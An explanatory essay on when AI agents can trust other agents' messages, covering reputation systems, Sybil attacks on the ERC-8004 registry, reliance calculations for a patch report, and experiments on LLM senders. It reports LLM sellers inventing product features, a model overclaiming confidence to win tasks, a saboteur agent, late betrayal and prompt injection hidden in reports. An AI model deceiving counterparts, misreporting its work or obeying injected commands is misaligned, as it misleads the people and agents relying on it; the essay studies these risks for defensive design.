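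- λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with good reputations. At the value used, about 3.6, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of zero.

A seller with a complaint rate of 0.05 pays no penalty. At a complaint rate of 0.175, the penalty is 0.1c for a seller with no reputation and 0.46c for one with a perfect reputation. The penalty is higher for trusted sellers because buyers are assumed to scrutinise them less, so each lie leads to fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues assumed the size of this effect and did not measure it.

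The forgiven rate solves a problem from the repeated game, where a 5% chance of misjudging an honest report made it impossible to deter lying. A platform that sees many sales can distinguish a seller with a normal number of mistaken complaints from one with far more complaints. But a careful liar can stay just below the limit. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2.3% of buyers, or 12.5% if satisfied buyers complained by mistake four times as often. When they told the models to try this strategy, the models lied too much and lost their reputations.

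The main test had 30 sellers competing over five rounds. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta system and 91% under a strong penalty with no forgiven rate. CARP also did best with all four models on a measure combining misled buyers and honest sellers' lost sales.

However, the penalty alone barely changed how often the models lied. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's prompt after its reputation dropped, telling it to reverse its last change because that change was hurting sales. When the note stayed in the prompt, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34 for the two closed ones. Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because the models lied freely when lying didn't affect their sales. But the note told the models what to do, so they may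 just have been following it.

The sellers in the comparison of penalty systems had this note in their prompts. A real platform usually can't edit a seller's prompt, so it would depend on the seller's operator to add a similar note. It could still protect buyers by directing them away from sellers with poor reputations. The comparison used real product catalogues but simulated complaints, and no seller could leave and return under a new name.

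### Cheap new names

In the beta system, an agent with no ratings scores 0.5, so any agent with more bad ratings than good ones would improve its score by starting again under a new name. More generally, no punishment can be worse than the treatment newcomers receive.

In the repeated game, where a lie gained 5 and being believed was worth 1 per round, ignoring a liar for eight rounds was enough to deter lying at a discount factor of 0.9. If agents can change names freely, receivers have to ignore every newcomer for eight rounds to get the same effect. An honest newcomer then loses 5.7 of the 10 it would have gained by being believed from the start. In 2001, Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed that when people can change names freely, no arrangement does much better than making newcomers earn trust in this way.

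Making newcomers wait doesn't work well for software agents, since a sender could register ten names and let them all wait at once. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) points out that AI agents can automate creating and coordinating identities. The test for newcomers has to be one whose burden grows with each added name, such as useful work or an entry fee. In the example, a fee of about 5.6 per name would be enough. Honest newcomers would also pay it, but somebody would receive the money, whereas nobody gains when receivers ignore accurate reports.

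Another remedy is to limit each person to one name. Friedman and Resnick proposed that an authority could issue these names without being able to link them to their holders' conduct. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a less private system for AI agents, in which an agent could enter a market only after its identifier was linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create.

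### Sybil attacks

An agent can also use many names at once. In 2002, John Douceur called this a Sybil attack and showed that it is always possible without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

Suppose a sender has 2 good ratings and 8 bad ones, so its beta score is 0.25. Another 33 good ratings from its own aliases would raise the score to 0.8. Discounting ratings from unknown raters makes this harder, but the aliases can build up records by rating one another.

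Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric scoring rule can resist such attacks unless the ratings have no effect on the scores. Under a symmetric rule, scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, and no agent has special status. An attacker can therefore copy the whole network using aliases, with one alias in the position of the most trusted agent. That alias gets the same score as the agent it imitates because the rule can't distinguish the copy from the original.

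Some asymmetric rules resist the attack. In one such rule, the receiver treats trust as flowing outwards from itself through links of limited capacity. If the honest agents it trusts extend at most 3 units to C, then C and all its aliases can't receive more than 3 units in total. *AgentValve* (2026) uses a bound of this kind to control payments between AI agents. A trusted starting point isn't enough by itself, since C doubled its trust with one alias in the EigenTrust example even though A was trusted in advance. Flow-based rules also give an honest newcomer no trust until somebody the receiver trusts vouches for it.

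### ERC-8004, an open registry for agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single party controls. The standard has three registries, for identities, ratings and independent checks of agents' work. An agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the token points to a description that the owner can edit.

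In a draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a client needed an agent's signed authorisation to give it a score from 0 to 100. An agent could have withheld permission from likely critics, and the draft acknowledged that it wouldn't prevent Sybil attacks. In the version in use, any wallet can rate an agent, except those of its owner and approved operators. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) explains that a rating can be any kind of number, with a tag such as "quality" or "cost". Only the wallet that submitted a rating can withdraw it, and the withdrawal remains public.

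For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
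| Ratings with no payment proof or link to a task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose wallets got their first funds from the same source. Unrelated people may get their first funds from the same exchange, so a shared source doesn't prove a Sybil attack. But the largest groups also gave long lists of agents the same scores and tags, which suggests automation.

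The registry's built-in summary is a simple average with no useful limit on the size of a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to 0. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one more top rating would raise the median agent's average to 90. Posting the 33 false ratings in the beta example would cost about nine cents on Base.

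The stakes were still low, with a median of $0.70 received by the agents on Base whose incoming payments Xiong and colleagues could trace. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether anyone relied on the scores or lost money as a result. The specification warns against using unfiltered averages and expects other services to assess the reviewers, but they found that these services didn't exist yet.

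Their recommendations include replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, requiring evidence of a real transaction, and limiting the influence of each group of wallets with a common funder. A median resists a few extreme ratings, but it fails when more than half of the ratings are false. The flagged reviewers supplied 96% of the ratings on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base, so replacing the average would not help much there without a way to exclude false reviewers. Requiring proof of payment would provide limited protection, because an agent can pay itself through an alias and keep the money. *Anduin* (2026) tries to make such manipulation costly by calculating ratings from payments that have settled on the blockchain.

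### What an AI agent's reputation belongs to

A reputation helps a receiver only if whatever earned it still determines the agent's behaviour. A person's name usually keeps referring to the same decision-maker, but an AI agent's operator can replace its model overnight, edit its prompt or run a thousand copies of it. The receiver therefore has to decide which entity the record describes.

| The record belongs to | What it can help predict | What can change while the record stays the same |
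|---|---|---|
| A model family | Habits that survive upgrades | Version, prompt and operator |
| A model version | Errors common to all its copies | Prompt, tools and operator |
| A prompt and set of tools | How that set-up affects behaviour | Model version and operator |
| An account | The behaviour of whatever is behind it | Everything, including the owner |
| An operator | How the operator responds to incentives | Model, prompt and tools |

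ERC-8004 attaches ratings to an account, so someone can buy an account with a good record and put a different agent behind it. In a forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer objected that a rated agent might not perform the same way after a sale. An agent can also have several records at once. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent with a separate identity and score on each of three blockchains.

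If the record is attached to a model version, evidence from every copy can be combined and a new copy inherits it. But many operators then share one reputation. Jean Tirole modelled such collective reputations in 1996. In his model, outsiders see only part of each member's own record, so they also judge members by their group.

Sharing a reputation weakens the incentive to protect it. In the earlier example, with a discount factor of 0.9, being believed in future is worth 9, more than the 5 that a lie gains. If 100 operators share a reputation and a lie by one of them reduces its value by 1%, the liar loses only 0.09. A bad collective reputation can also persist after the members who caused it have left. New members gain little from behaving well if outsiders distrust them anyway, so they may behave badly and confirm the distrust. Tirole showed that, for this reason, a temporary rise in corruption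 can have lasting effects.

A receiver can do better by keeping separate records for honesty and error. A strategic sender's honesty depends largely on what its operator stands to gain, so the operator's record is the more useful guide to h, the probability that the sender is truthful. The model version and its tests are a better guide to the error rate e. When the model changes, the receiver can keep the operator's record but should estimate e again. In Affonso's tests, for example, cooperation almost disappeared over successive releases of OpenAI's small models.

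If the operator's record supports an h of 0.9, the condition h(1 − e) ≥ 0.625 holds as long as the new version misses no more than about three bad patches in ten. The receiver can test this by giving the new version patches with known faults. The receiver also needs to know which version it is using, and an operator could misreport that unless secure hardware signs a record of the model that ran.

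An agent can behave badly despite a good reputation, even when its version is correctly identified and its operator is honest. Hu and Rong (2025) note in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that a language model can follow instructions contained in another agent's message. They recommend relying on proofs and deposits for actions with serious consequences, and using reputation as an additional signal.

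## Deciding whether to act on an AI agent's message

Each of the game-theoretic models isolates one reason to believe a message, but a receiver with a patch report in front of it has to combine them. It can work through seven questions, in an order that often lets it stop early:

1. What would it gain by acting on a true report, and lose by acting on a false one?
2. Would the sender gain if the receiver believed a false report?
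3. Is the sender able to find out whether the report is true?
4. What would a false report cost the sender, allowing for the chance that nobody detects it?
5. What can the receiver check before it acts, and how much would the check cost?
6. Who else says the same thing, and could they have copied it or made the same mistake?
7. Whose record is the receiver relying on, and what was at stake when they earned it?

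The stake comes first because it determines how much evidence the receiver needs. If the receiver would lose only 5 by installing a bad patch, the probability that the patch is good has to exceed only 5/15, or one in three. Its prior is 0.6, so it can install the patch without reading the report. The receiver should work out the stake for itself, since a sender that wants a dangerous patch installed has a reason to call it minor. The sender's record comes last because the receiver can't easily interpret a run of accurate reports without knowing what the sender could have gained from a false one.

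### The patch at two stakes

Suppose the receiver thinks the sender is truthful with probability 0.85, and a truthful sender's tests wrongly pass 5% of bad patches. A strategic sender profits from every installation, has no deposit at risk and always reports "passed". The probability that a bad patch comes with a "passed" report is then 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 = 0.1925, so after "passed" the patch is good with probability

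0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1925) = 0.89.

That is above the threshold of 0.8, so the receiver acts and gains about 4.3 on average. A test that catches 90% of false reports and rejects no true ones would raise the average gain to 8.4, so the receiver should still run it before acting if it costs less than 4.1.

Now suppose the patch is for a payment system, and a bad one would lose 400. The threshold rises to 400/410, or 0.976, and acting on the report alone would lose about 37 on average. The receiver has to check. If the same test finds nothing wrong, the probability that the patch is good rises to

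0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.01925) = 0.987,

which is enough. The table compares this test with other evidence the receiver might get.

| Evidence in addition to the report | Probability that the patch is good | Enough when the loss is 400? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.886 | No |
| The receiver reruns the sender's own tests | 0.968 | No |
| A deposit deters every deliberate lie | 0.968 | No |
| An equally reliable sender agrees, with a 5% chance that it copied | 0.971 | No |
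| An equally reliable sender agrees, with no chance that it copied | 0.976 | Only just |
| A new test catches 90% of false reports | 0.987 | Yes |

Rerunning the sender's tests exposes most lies, and a large enough deposit deters lying, but neither finds faults the tests miss. At this stake, the receiver could rely on even a known honest sender only if that sender's tests missed fewer than 3.75% of bad patches. A second sender's agreement is just enough to justify acting if the two senders are fully independent, but not if there is even a 0.3% chance that one copied the other.

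### A lie saved for the right moment

The receiver probably got its figure of 0.85 from the sender's record. By Sobel's argument about friends and enemies, a record earned on patches that could lose only 40 may be no evidence of honesty at this stake, so the receiver may have to return to its belief from before it saw the record. If that belief was h = 0.5, the patch is good with probability 0.966 even after the 90% test, and installing it loses about 4 on average. With this test, h must be at least 0.66 to justify installing the patch. If the test caught more than about 96% of false reports, the receiver could install the patch regardless of who sent the report.

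A sender has reason to save a lie for a high-stakes message only if its own gain rises with the stakes. An agent that earns 1 per installation gains no more from a false report about the payment system than from any other false report, but an agent working for a thief might gain a great deal. Hu and Rong list this late betrayal as a weakness of both deposits and reputations, because an agent can behave well in small transactions and then cheat in one worth more than its deposit.

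The 90% figure may not hold against such a sender either. If the sender knows the test, it can write a bad patch that passes, so the receiver should use tests the sender hasn't seen.

### Unstable types and unknown payoffs

Game theorists usually give each sender a fixed type, but an LLM agent's conduct depends on its model, its prompt and whatever it has read since it started, all of which can change. Suppose an agent's record supports an h of 0.95, but there is a one-in-five chance that somebody has since replaced its model or prompt. If we treat a changed agent like an unfamiliar one, and unfamiliar agents are truthful half the time, then h is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86.

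Hu and Rong recommend reassessing an agent after a security incident or a change of model or owner, and treating a major update as the start of a probation period. These checks don't cover changes during a conversation, when another agent may gradually talk a well-behaved agent into something it would normally refuse. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, add that agents affect one another's behaviour, so a market of agents keeps changing even if nobody updates anything.

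The receiver also has to know what the sender stands to gain. For an LLM agent, this could mean what its operator earns or what its training and prompt lead it to pursue, and the two may differ. Even when the payoffs are known, they don't fully predict what a language model will do. In one test of their penalty system CARP, Yang and colleagues reminded the sellers in every round that fabrication would lower their reputation and then their sales. The sellers often wrote that they were correcting themselves, but about half of the claims they added were still false.

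Arghal and colleagues found a different mismatch between theory and behavior. The theory predicts that an agent whose reputation one failure could ruin will bluff more once the current fee outweighs that risk, and that an agent whose reputation is safe will not change. Their model bluffed more in both cases, and the increase was about as large when its reputation was safe (16 percentage points against 12).

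The patch calculation avoids part of this problem by assuming that a strategic sender passes every bad patch. If the actual sender lies less often, the receiver is only being too cautious. The calculation still needs a value for h, which is hard to estimate because LLM agents are unstable.

### Messages that act on the receiver

In game-theoretic models of trust, a message can change only what the receiver believes, so the receiver can safely read an unreliable report and ignore it. An LLM, however, receives both its instructions and other agents' reports as text, and it may follow a command hidden in a report. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

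The danger of an injection can be represented as an expected loss, but not as a likelihood ratio. At the original stakes, the reports are worth about 2.9 per patch to the receiver, averaged over all patches, including those it doesn't install. If a successful injection would lose the receiver 1,000, the reports are worth reading only if fewer than about 3 in 1,000 contain one.

Hu and Rong recommend treating everything from another agent as hostile, and separating the model that makes plans from the program that carries them out. For the patch, a small program could give the receiver only the word "passed" or "failed". That would restore the situation the theory describes but discard any other useful detail.

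A report can also mislead a language model without containing any command. Yang and colleagues had four models act as buyers and compare two listings for the same product, one honest and one with invented features added. Llama-3.3-70B preferred the listing with invented features almost every time, and GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash did so at least 95% of the time. Gemma-3-27B preferred it 80% of the time with one invented feature and at least 90% of the time with several. A longer feature list would be a sensible reason to choose a product if sellers were honest, but any seller can invent a feature, so a buyer that knows sellers are competing should give such claims little weight.

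### Why LLM senders looked transparent in one study and deceptive in two

A receiver with no record of a sender's past behavior might turn to experiments on language models, but the results of three from 2026 seem to conflict. Senders in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' study revealed almost everything they knew in their messages. The model that Arghal and colleagues tested claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. Sellers in Yang and colleagues' study invented most of the claims they added. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the conflict.

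| | Hasani Balyani and colleagues | Arghal and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender reported | Usually a number | High or low confidence | A list of product features |
| What its payoff rewarded | An action slightly higher than the receiver's best one | Getting every task | Winning every sale |
| What the prompt said | Neutral, or stressed payoff or honesty | It was strategic and should maximise its fees | Be honest, but beat competitors |
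| What the researchers measured | How much a receiver that knew the sender's habits could recover | How often the report was false | What share of the added claims was false |

Part of the disagreement comes from the last row. The "transparent" senders exaggerated too, but by a constant amount that a receiver could learn to subtract.

That correction works only if the sender can report enough different values. Suppose a sender adds 0.12 to the truth but can report only whether the state is above or below 0.6. It will report "above" for every state over 0.48, so its report will be false for a fifth of the states below 0.6, and the receiver can't tell these false reports from true ones.

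A finer scale doesn't always solve the problem. In the mathematics test by Arghal and colleagues, the model could state any level of confidence, but its reports still became less informative under the game's incentives. One reason may be that confidence can't exceed 100%. The model's average was already 82% without the incentives, which left little room to exaggerate its confidence in its best answers.

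The conflict of interest was also much milder in the first study. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used biases of up to 0.12, and in that game cheap talk stops being credible when the bias reaches 0.25. An agent that wants every task, even those it will probably fail, has a far stronger reason to mislead. Yang and colleagues found that fabrication was negligible when a seller's product had no close competitor and rose sharply when sellers offered the same products. Honesty instructions explain less of the difference, since they had little effect in the two studies that tried them.

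Differences between the language models may also have contributed. Only Llama-3.3-70B appears in more than one of the studies, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues left it out of their pooled results. Testing the same models on all three tasks would show how much each explanation matters.

The patch report case resembles the two studies in which senders looked deceptive, because the report has two possible values and the sender benefits from every "passed". Without other evidence, the receiver shouldn't expect the sender's training to keep the report truthful.

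### Languages that assumed sincerity

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s, when they designed standard languages for software agents. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) based its standard on Arcol, a language that defined a message by what the agents believed and intended. For example, an agent could inform another that it was raining only if it believed it was raining and believed that the other agent didn't.

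The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objected that such definitions don't suit agents built by different people for different purposes, because there is no uniform way to determine what those agents believe. Without knowing whether an agent believes its own message, nobody can tell whether it is following the standard. Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, adds that FIPA's definitions assume sincerity and cooperation. In the patch example, that amounts to setting h to 1 by definition, so the language can't describe a sale or a negotiation in which one side may lie.

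The alternative is to define a message by the public commitment it creates. Someone who bids at an auction owes the price if the bid wins, whatever they privately intended. Similarly, "passed" could commit the sender to the claim that named tests ran on this version of the code without failures. Anyone with a reliable log could check that claim, and a contract could make the sender forfeit its deposit if the claim was false. Smyth and colleagues' test for overclaiming works the same way.

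This definition makes it easier to establish that the sender has broken its commitment, which improves the record the receiver uses to estimate h. The receiver still can't determine from the definition how likely the sender is to break its commitment.

### Six ways a protocol can support trust

Newer protocols for AI agents combine several forms of assurance. Hu and Rong sort these into six kinds, which the table lists with the question each helps a receiver answer.

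| Trust model | What the receiver relies on | Question it helps to answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Signed credentials, often from a third party | Who is the sender, and is it able to do this? | A credential can outlast the conduct that earned it |
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | What does the sender say it can do? | Nothing makes the description true |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence | What can the receiver check? | It can show what ran, but not whether that was the right thing to do |
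| Stake | Collateral that the agent can lose | What would a false report cost the sender? | It doesn't deter breaches that nobody detects |
| Reputation | Ratings of past dealings | Whose record counts? | Agents can fake ratings or betray trust later |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | How much could the receiver lose? | It makes the agent less useful, and the agent may escape the limits |

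Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A) relies mainly on claims and constraint. Each agent publishes a card describing its skills, and the companies involved control who can connect. This works when the companies already know the participants, but a stranger has little reason to believe the card. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed with PayPal and others, relies on briefs and proof. A signed mandate shows that the user authorised a purchase, but not that the agent chose well. ERC-8004 supports most of the six trust models, but an agent can avoid the stronger ones unless the other side requires them.

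Constraint is unusual in that it lowers the reliance threshold instead of raising the receiver's belief. If the receiver installs the payment patch with automatic rollback, which cuts the loss from 400 to 40, the threshold returns to 0.8, and the original report, with a probability of 0.89, is enough. Collateral can have a similar effect if the receiver gets the money as compensation, as Hu and Rong recommend. They would base such penalties on faults that others can reproduce, so that nobody can profit from a false accusation.

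They also propose four tiers of protection:

- For reading public information or drafting text, claims and any available credentials are enough.
- Small, reversible actions require signed requests, modest deposits and a minimum reputation.
- Actions with serious consequences require proof or confirmation by several parties, and deposits or insurance matched to the worst possible loss.
- Where lives are at risk, every safeguard applies and people must oversee the decision.

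The patch calculation supports the general idea. A good record was enough to justify acting on the message when the loss was 40, but when the loss was 400, even certainty that the sender was honest was not enough. But the tiers are qualitative advice that Hu and Rong haven't tested in an experiment, and a receiver would need its own calculation to set the boundaries between them.

Setting the deposit equal to the worst possible loss could also discourage honest senders. In the earlier example, a deposit of 20 was enough to deter lying, but honest senders would stop reporting good patches if it rose above 100, so they would not report at 400. Insurance could cover the receiver's remaining loss without requiring such a large deposit.

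### Forming trust and using it

A receiver can estimate other agents' trustworthiness well and still fail to act on that estimate. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a negotiation game called TASMAN. Five agents, all running on the same language model in the main tests, negotiated over 20 projects in sequence. Each project had five issues, such as budget and location, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. Every project had at least seven possible deals that would leave all four honest agents better off than no deal.

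After each game, the agents scored one another's trustworthiness, and only those scores carried over to the next game. Some agents got only the scores, while others also got guidance on what the scores meant and how to use them when proposing and voting. The study concentrated on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, because the other models tried either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals that were worse for them than no deal.

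The agents soon identified the saboteur. In the version with two hard bargainers among the honest agents, they gave it the lowest score in at least 82.5% of assessments by the fifth game. The table shows how often negotiations ended in agreement when the agents chose their own criteria for the scores.

| Model and honest agents | No scores | Scores only | Scores and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% |
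| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% |

Scores alone didn't improve results significantly under any scoring method. With guidance, Grok's agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points. Gemini's rose by up to 16 points with one hard bargainer but didn't rise significantly with two. The guidance didn't help significantly when the researchers replaced the scores with random numbers or set them all to 0.5, so the agents also needed accurate scores.

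Sarker and colleagues then gave guided Grok agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 points, depending on the scoring method. The unguided agents therefore already had the information they needed to do better. With two hard bargainers, the gains were smaller and could have been due to chance.

The way the agents voted explains much of the problem. The saboteur could be expected to vote against a good deal, so one more vote against it would usually make it fail. In about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations with two hard bargainers, one of the bargainers had joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that suited every honest agent. That bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

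Suppose an agent values the current offer at 77 and no deal at 67, and hopes to get a deal worth 92 by waiting. Waiting makes sense only if its chance of getting the 92 is above 40%. Knowing that another agent will block everything should lower its estimate of that chance, but a trust score doesn't provide the new estimate.

The saboteur's aim never changed, and it had nothing to gain by first earning trust, so it was probably easier to identify than a sender that stays honest until the stakes are high. The result still suggests that an LLM receiver may install the patch even when it assigns the report a 0.89 probability of being true, below the threshold of 0.976. Ordinary code can make that comparison reliably, while the language model collects the evidence.

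One of the scoring methods in TASMAN already divided the work this way. The language model counted each agent's good and bad actions, and the beta reputation formula turned the counts into a score. In the version with two hard bargainers, this was the only method to identify the saboteur in more than 89% of assessments in every condition.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) lets agents choose whom to deal with, unlike a negotiation with fixed participants. In this open-source simulation, agents for consumers and businesses find one another, ask questions, negotiate and complete transactions. It is designed to measure the economic gains from such markets and the agents' vulnerability to manipulation and bias. Researchers could use it to test whether a buyer's agent that uses the seven questions makes better purchases than one that only reads the sellers' messages.
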